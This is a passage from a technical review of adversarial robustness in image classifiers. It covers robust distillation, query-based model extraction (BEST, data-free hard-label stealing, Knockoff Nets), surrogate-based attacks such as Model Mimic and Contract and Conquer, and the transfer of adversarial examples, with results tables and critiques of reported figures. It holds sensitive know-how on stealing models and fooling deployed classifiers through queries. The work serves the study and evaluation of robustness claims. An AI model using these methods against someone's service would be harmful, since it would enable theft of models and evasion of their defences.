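The MobileNetV2 student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 38.21% robust accuracy, 86% of its teacher's. A ResNet-18 student of the same teacher reached 40.13%. Random flips and crops of the training images helped because they give the student the teacher's outputs at more points. Without them, the MobileNetV2 student reached 32.05%. Adding adversarial examples computed against the teacher raised its accuracy only from 38.21% to 38.33%.

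In the fourth row, the student is eight points more accurate than its teacher on clean images but has almost none of the teacher's robustness. The teacher had probably fitted its training images so closely that its outputs on them nearly matched the true labels, so the student learned roughly what it would have learned from the labels alone.

Another of Goldblum and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They mixed the true labels into the loss for the student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18:

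| Weight on the true labels | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| 1% | 82.93 | 28.36 |
| 5% | 91.58 | 9.65 |
| 50% | 92.14 | 2.73 |

Even a 1% weight on the true labels lowered robust accuracy by ten points. Shao and colleagues gave the true labels a weight of one half, which probably explains most of the gap between their robust accuracy of 5.97% and the 21.69% that Goldblum and colleagues got with the same kinds of teacher and student. People training a surrogate normally leave the true labels out, so 21.69% is the better guide to what a surrogate would inherit.

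All of this requires only the teacher's probabilities on natural images, which many interfaces return. The version without flips and crops would take 50,000 queries. But it worked well for only one of the four robust teachers in the table, and a client can't choose how the owner trained the target.

### Attacking the student during distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' main method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), attacks the student throughout training. For each image x it takes these steps:

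1. Compute the teacher's probabilities for x itself.
2. Use PGD on the student to find a nearby image x + δ on which the student's loss is high.
3. Adjust the student so that its probabilities for x + δ move towards the teacher's for x.

The MobileNetV2 student of the TRADES teacher reached 50.42% robust accuracy with ARD, compared with 21.69% with natural images alone. On CIFAR-100, with a 7% weight on the true labels, the student reached 27.64%, almost as high as its teacher's 28.36%. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled the adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, the student reached 51.21%, higher than its teacher's 44.46%.

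ARD also suits a black-box target, although it was designed for teachers that the trainer owns. The teacher receives only the natural image, and the attack uses the student's gradients. A client could replace the true label in the attack with the target's label.

Most of the robustness comes from training on adversarial examples rather than from the teacher. A MobileNetV2 trained adversarially without a teacher reached 46.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ARD added 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, ARD added 4.8 points to a baseline of 22.80%.

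Gradient matching can be combined with ARD. In Shao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where the true labels again had a weight of one half, ARD alone gave 20.73% robust accuracy and the two combined versions gave 25.85% and 27.50%. They could not get ARD to converge on ImageNet.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

Later research has tried to make robust distillation more dependable. *ProARD* (2025) uses progressive distillation to produce a wide range of robust students. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, explain why results depend so heavily on the teacher and why a more robust teacher sometimes makes the student worse.

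Lee and Chung trained each of several architectures 60 times, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 models got wrong. There were 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. They call these images robustly unlearnable for the architecture. Because larger networks can learn many of them, the difficulty depends partly on the student's capacity.

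Lee and Chung's theoretical model has two classes and two useful features, one of which the student cannot represent. On an image that contains only that feature, the student has no robust basis for an answer, and its probability for the true class starts near 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient on the student's score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the image does not change the student. If the teacher gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student towards a confident answer, which it can reach only by memorising random noise in that image. They prove that this noise eventually outweighs the robust feature that the student did learn.

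The confident teacher in this model is robust because it uses a real feature that the student cannot represent. An excellent teacher can therefore still produce a fragile student. In experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty on the images the student could not learn was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Lee and Chung suggest using this uncertainty to choose a teacher. A client who cannot change the teacher could instead choose a larger student, which would have fewer images it could not learn.

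### Extracting a robust model through queries

Researchers who study model theft have tested the same question with query access alone. *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind DUCD), presents BEST, an attack that needs only hard labels. The attacker has 5,000 images from the target's general domain and starts the surrogate from a public pre-trained network. BEST adds random noise to each image, then alters it in small steps until the surrogate's probabilities are as close to uniform as possible. The target labels the altered image, and the surrogate trains on that label. BEST makes new altered images as the surrogate changes, so each further pass over the 5,000 images uses another 5,000 queries.

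These uncertain examples lie near the surrogate's decision boundaries, where labels give the most information about how far the target's boundary is from the surrogate's. Adversarial examples also lie near boundaries, but Li, Xu and colleagues argue that they contain features that lower clean accuracy and make the surrogate overfit.

They first tested existing methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives results at the end of extraction, in per cent. The agreement column appears to show accuracy against the target's labels. JBDA is the early active method that alters images using the surrogate's derivatives.

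| Method | Clean accuracy | Agreement | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 74.12 | 81.58 | 3.22 |
| JBDA | 63.96 | 71.36 | 13.24 |
| ARD | 51.86 | 58.18 | 19.36 |

The most robust of the three surrogates agreed least with the target on clean images. ARD peaked at 29.98% robust accuracy, then lost a third of that as training continued. Li, Xu and colleagues report that BEST improved on JBDA by 13 points in robust accuracy and 8 points in clean accuracy.

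They also say that a robust model cannot be obtained from clean samples alone, but Goldblum and colleagues' results of 38.21% and 40.13% contradict this. Their attacker had only a tenth as many images as Goldblum and colleagues used, and it saw only hard labels in the experiments they cite for the claim. Hard labels don't show how unsure a robust target is about an image, and that information may be what passes on robustness.

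Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, removed the need for real images. They train a generator to produce images that the current surrogate assigns to chosen classes, then alter those images in ten steps that increase the entropy of the surrogate's probabilities. They argue that BEST's uniform target pulls queries towards the few places where all the classes meet, and they increase entropy instead to spread the queries along boundaries between smaller groups of similar classes. They also drop BEST's limit on how far an image may move.

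Their default CIFAR-10 budget was 38.4 million queries. Target and surrogate were both ResNet-18s, and the target had ordinary adversarial training. Yuan and colleagues also reran BEST, which had real images, and tested other kinds of query within their own framework. The attack in this table is 20-step PGD at radius 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.57 | 51.31 |
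| BEST | 67.31 | 27.48 |
| Generated images, adversarial training on the target's labels | 36.15 | 11.87 |
| Generated images, adversarial examples as queries | 67.78 | 28.20 |
| Generated images, uncertain examples as queries | 74.24 | 35.00 |
| Generated images, high-entropy examples as queries | 77.86 | 40.07 |

Under AutoAttack, the best surrogate's robust accuracy was 39.51% and the target's was 47.91%. Halving the number of queries reduced the surrogate's robust accuracy to between 34.73% and 36.42%, depending on which setting Yuan and colleagues changed. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 51.94% clean and 19.30% robust accuracy, compared with the target's 56.76% and 26.84%. Training the target with STAT-AWP, a stronger defence than ordinary adversarial training, lowered the surrogate's robust accuracy to 37.73%, in line with Lee and Chung's warning about teachers.

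These are the best query-only results of the three studies, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the two models agree. Given their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, the models could disagree on anywhere from 4.71% to 39.57% of test images. Their similar robust accuracies do not narrow this range much, since the models could withstand attacks on different images.

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, do report agreement. They used Knockoff Nets to copy ResNet-34 targets into VGG-16 surrogates, an older architecture. The targets returned probabilities for up to 50,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For targets trained on SVHN, these were the results in per cent:

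| Target's training | Queries | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15,000 | 96.14 | 57.17 | 57.50 |
| Adversarial, PGD at 0.10 | 15,000 | 96.47 | 65.39 | 65.83 |
| Ordinary | 50,000 | 96.14 | 84.29 | 84.84 |
| Adversarial, PGD at 0.05 | 50,000 | 96.40 | 86.76 | 87.37 |

Adversarially trained targets were easier to copy, especially with few queries. But even the best surrogate disagreed with its target on 12.63% of clean images, far more than the MixMatch surrogates that Jagielski and colleagues trained on the same dataset.

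Khaled and colleagues conclude that robustness passes to the surrogate too. They plot robust accuracy without giving figures, and their explanation indicates that they computed the adversarial examples against the target. Such examples test whether the target's weaknesses also affect the surrogate. A surrogate could resist all of them and still be easy to fool with examples computed from its own weights, so the result doesn't establish that the surrogates are robust. The targets may not have been very robust, because Khaled and colleagues added precomputed adversarial examples to the training data instead of computing new ones against the network at each step.

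### Robust accuracy is not a certificate

None of these experiments certifies any images, and the measured robust accuracy can be far too high if the attack is weak. For example, Shao and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet at a radius of 0.003. Its robust accuracy was 24.6% under PGD but only 6.0% under AutoAttack.

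Certifying a robust surrogate still requires running a verifier or smoothing the surrogate, and either method may certify far fewer images than withstand the attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends to an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74 from its center, so Gaussian smoothing would have to certify at least that ℓ₂ radius to cover the whole ball. The noise-trained network in Salman and colleagues' table certified only 13% of images at the smaller radius of 1.50.

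### Two directions of inheritance

A robust target can have a fragile surrogate, as happened with the WideResNet teachers. If a surrogate fails certification or has low robust accuracy, that is therefore only weak evidence that the target isn't robust. The cause may be the training loss, the choice of queries or the surrogate's limited capacity, and a client can change all of these and try again.

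A fragile target can also have a robust surrogate, which is more dangerous for someone who relies on certificates. Shao and colleagues distilled the vision transformer into a ResNet-18 using gradient matching. Under AutoAttack at radius 0.003, the student's robust accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 6.0% for its teacher. So on at least 19% of the images, the student withstood the attack and its teacher didn't. DUCD's surrogate also seems to get its robustness from noise training rather than from its target.

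ARD queries the target only on natural images, so a robust target and a fragile one that give identical answers on those images would produce the same robust surrogate.

A surrogate's robustness is better evidence about the target when nothing in the surrogate's training encouraged robustness. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, students distilled on natural images had 0.0% robust accuracy when the teacher had ordinary training, and about 40% in the best case when it had adversarial training. If a client distils a target in this way and the surrogate withstands strong attacks, the client has some reason to think that the owner trained the target for robustness. This does not rule out exceptions near any particular image, such as those that the checksum backdoor creates.

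## Using the surrogate to show that the target is not robust

A certificate covers every point in a ball, so a single exception refutes it. A client who finds an adversarial example on the surrogate can send it to the target. If the target's label changes too, the target isn't robust at that distance. This holds however the client found the example, however often the two models disagree elsewhere, and even if they give it different wrong labels. DeepPAC's simple affine functions were enough to find an adversarial example for Baidu's image service.

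Even a low attack success rate can disprove a specific robustness claim. Suppose a provider claims 90% robust accuracy at some radius, and the target labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. If adversarial examples from the surrogate within that radius fool the target on 80 of those 950 images, its robust accuracy on the test set is at most 87%, and the claim is false.

An adversarial example at distance 0.1 doesn't show whether the target is robust at smaller distances. It also doesn't refute the claim about the smoothed target, which may still give the original and adversarial images the same label.

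A surrogate that is good for certification may work poorly for this search, because it has no adversarial examples inside its certified radius. For example, Shao and colleagues' ResNet-18 student withstood attack on many images where its vision-transformer teacher did not. A client attacking the student on those images would have found no adversarial example to send to the teacher.

### Repeated distillation near one image

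*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov et al., 2024) improves the surrogate around a single image x. It trains the surrogate on the target's probabilities for a few images, searches for images near x that fool the surrogate, and sends these candidates to the target. It then adds the target's answers to the training set, trains a new surrogate and repeats.

They prove that some round must produce an adversarial example for the target, assuming, among other things, that one is always found for the surrogate. This holds because an endless series of candidates in a bounded region must include pairs that are arbitrarily close together, and a surrogate that has learned the target's answer at one candidate will nearly match the target at another close by. The theorem gives no limit on the number of rounds and applies only when the target returns probabilities.

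In their CIFAR-10 tests, the target was a ResNet-50 with 82% accuracy, and the radius was 0.05 per pixel value. A small convolutional surrogate that started with ten training images needed 32.8 queries on average, but it never succeeded with only five initial images and five candidates per round. A ResNet-18 surrogate that started with 600 images needed 530 queries, apparently not counting those for the initial images. Lukyanov and colleagues don't report how often the surrogates agreed with the target, but a network that has seen a few dozen images can hardly match it on most of CIFAR-10.

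Repeated distillation seems to have helped little. Among runs that succeeded, about 66% of candidates fooled the target after one round and 68% after seventeen.

### The bound in Contract and Conquer

*Contract And Conquer* (CAC; Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) limits the number of rounds by shrinking the search region. It also works with hard labels. After each failed candidate, the step to the next one can be at most t times as long as the previous step, where t is a contraction factor below 1. The next candidate must also stay within the original ℓ∞ radius δ of x. With t = 0.99, each step is at least 1% shorter than the one before.

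The theorem makes three assumptions about the surrogates:

- At every training point, including all earlier candidates, the surrogate gives the target's label with a margin above 2ε.
- Its class scores change by at most γ per unit of ℓ∞ distance.
- In every round, the search finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in the current region.

By the first two assumptions, the surrogate's label can't change within ε/γ of a training point. The theorem says that CAC succeeds no later than round N, where N is the smallest number for which

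tᴺ · δ ≤ ε/γ.

For example, if δ = 0.125, t = 0.99, ε = 0.25 and γ = 10, then ε/γ is 0.025 and N is 161. With t = 0.5, N would be only 3, but the region would shrink so fast that it might soon contain no adversarial examples for the surrogate.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the target labels x "cat", and the latest candidate is within ε/γ of the previous one. Then the surrogate gives both candidates the same label, which isn't "cat" because the latest candidate fools the surrogate. The surrogate learned its label for the previous candidate from the target, so the target had already mislabelled that candidate.

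This proves slightly less than the theorem states. CAC stops only when both models give a candidate the same wrong label, but the proof shows only that the target's label was wrong. With three or more classes, the target might have labelled the image "dog" while that round's surrogate labelled it "fox". A client would want to stop in that case anyway, since the image is already an adversarial example for the target.

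### What happens when the target is robust

If the target is robust throughout the original region, the region contains no adversarial example for CAC to find, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. If the first two hold, the third fails.

Suppose each input is a single number, x is 0, δ is 1, t is 0.5 and ε/γ is 0.125. The target returns "cat" everywhere between −1 and 1. The first surrogate has an adversarial example at 0.8, the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.37. The target labels all three points "cat", and each new surrogate learns the labels collected so far. The next search covers only points within 0.065 of 0.37. The surrogate must return "cat" throughout that region, so the search finds no fourth adversarial example.

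The search would end the same way if the target returned "dog" around −0.6, because the shrinking region moved away from that point after the first round. CAC's failure to find an adversarial example therefore does not certify that the target is robust, even in the region where the search began.

Chistyakova and Pautov say that the assumptions about fitting the training points and finding adversarial examples can be verified in practice. A client can check both after each round, but can't know in advance that they will keep holding. The client also can't calculate N at the start, because γ has to cover every later surrogate.

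### The reported results

Chistyakova and Pautov tested CAC on 100 correctly classified images per experiment, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. CAC found an adversarial example for every image. The table compares its hard-label results with those of GeoDA, an attack that uses no surrogate. Distances are ℓ∞ averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Target | CAC queries | CAC distance | GeoDA distance | GeoDA success (%) |
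|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 488 | 0.153 | 0.180 | 100 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B, a vision transformer | 489 | 0.165 | 0.190 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 291 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 490 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 94 |

The query counts are close to the budgets, which were 300 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 500 for the other targets. When CAC succeeds early, it restarts with a smaller radius and uses the remaining queries to look for a closer example, so the counts don't show how soon it first succeeded.

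Chistyakova and Pautov report an average distance of 0.153 on ImageNet, which is impossible if every candidate stays within 0.125 of the original image, as their stated method requires. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they say that each search starts from a copy of the image with every pixel value randomly shifted by up to 0.125. If their code then allowed another 0.125 from that copy, the total could reach 0.25.

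Their results for a rival method, Square Attack, also suggest that the actual limit was 0.25. They list its radius as 32/255, or 0.125, but report a distance of exactly 0.250 for every image. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 0.125 gives an ℓ₂ norm of 48.5, but they report an average of 89.3, so the 0.250 isn't just a misprint. CAC's radius may also have been larger than stated.

An average of 0.153 is about 39/255, almost ten times the usual ImageNet test radius of 4/255. Such examples show that the target is not robust at large radii, but they do not settle whether it is robust at 4/255.

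The experiments don't test the theorem's bound. CAC starts with 300 labelled images, which leaves about 200 queries on ImageNet, or 20 rounds of ten candidates. Since 0.99²⁰ is 0.82, the bound would guarantee success within 20 rounds only if ε/γ were at least 0.102, which would mean that the surrogate had no adversarial example within 26/255 of x.

Even with one candidate per round, 200 rounds would require ε/γ to be at least 0.017, or about 4.3/255. Ordinary networks rarely meet that condition. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an attack with full access to an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on all 500 images at 4/255. For a surrogate that fragile, N is at least 207. CAC reached its perfect success rate well before the guarantee applied, so that rate must have come from how easily adversarial examples carry over at these distances.

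(The CIFAR-10 test with a budget of 300 can't have started with 300 labelled images, because no queries would have been left for candidates.)

### When adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one model and also fools another. Most research on transfer uses surrogates trained independently on the same task, so it shows what a client could expect without distillation.

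Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on a collection of 181 models, some trained ordinarily and others with published defences such as adversarial training. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate, averaged over attacks and targets. The defended surrogate has the median robustness in their collection.

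| Dataset and radius | Target | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 71.43 | 20.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Defended | 2.54 | 9.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 33.21 | 8.16 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Defended | 1.70 | 4.22 |

Attacks transferred best when the surrogate and target were both ordinary or both defended. Among defended surrogates, greater robustness didn't reliably improve transfer.

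*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found the same pattern on ImageNet at 4/255. Switching from ordinary to robust surrogates lowered the average attack success rate by 35.19 points against an ordinary ResNet-50 and raised it by 6.42 points against robust targets.

Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between networks that share an architecture. Wang and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 to compare two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They found that 0.4% of the ordinary network's adversarial examples fooled the robust one, and 5.6% of the robust network's fooled the ordinary one. Among four robust classifiers with different architectures, an average of 5.8% transferred, which is a substantial fraction of the 14.2% to 42.0% that PGD achieved with full access to those classifiers.

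Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reach a different conclusion about ordinary targets. They found that robust surrogates were better than ordinary ones against both ordinary and robust targets. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and tested transfer between a selection of ordinary and robust models at 16/255. Examples from robust surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for examples from ordinary surrogates. The accuracy of robust targets fell to 13.16% with examples from robust surrogates and 48.09% with examples from ordinary ones.

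The larger radius probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues argue that changes of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse many classifiers, even if those classifiers share no particular weakness. At that radius, adversarial examples from a robust Swin-B transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Awad and colleagues' robust models were also only mildly robust, because they were trained against changes of 2/255.

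A client who doesn't know how the owner trained the target could therefore try two surrogates, one from ordinary distillation and one from adversarially robust distillation. Checking an example from either surrogate takes one query to the target. The owner could also say whether the target is defended. In Fenaux and colleagues' game-theoretic analysis, this disclosure raises an attacker's expected success by at most 1.04 percentage points, although they present it as a conflict between transparency and security.

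If no adversarial examples transfer from the surrogate to the target, the client has learned little about whether the target is robust. For one adversarially trained ResNet-50, Djilani and colleagues report that AutoAttack, with full access to the weights, succeeded on 43.84% of ImageNet images at a perturbation size of 4/255. The best attack using a single ordinary surrogate succeeded on 2.92%. A client who relied on that attack would have missed at least 93% of the images on which AutoAttack succeeded. Square Attack, which needs queries but no surrogate, succeeded on 16.05%.
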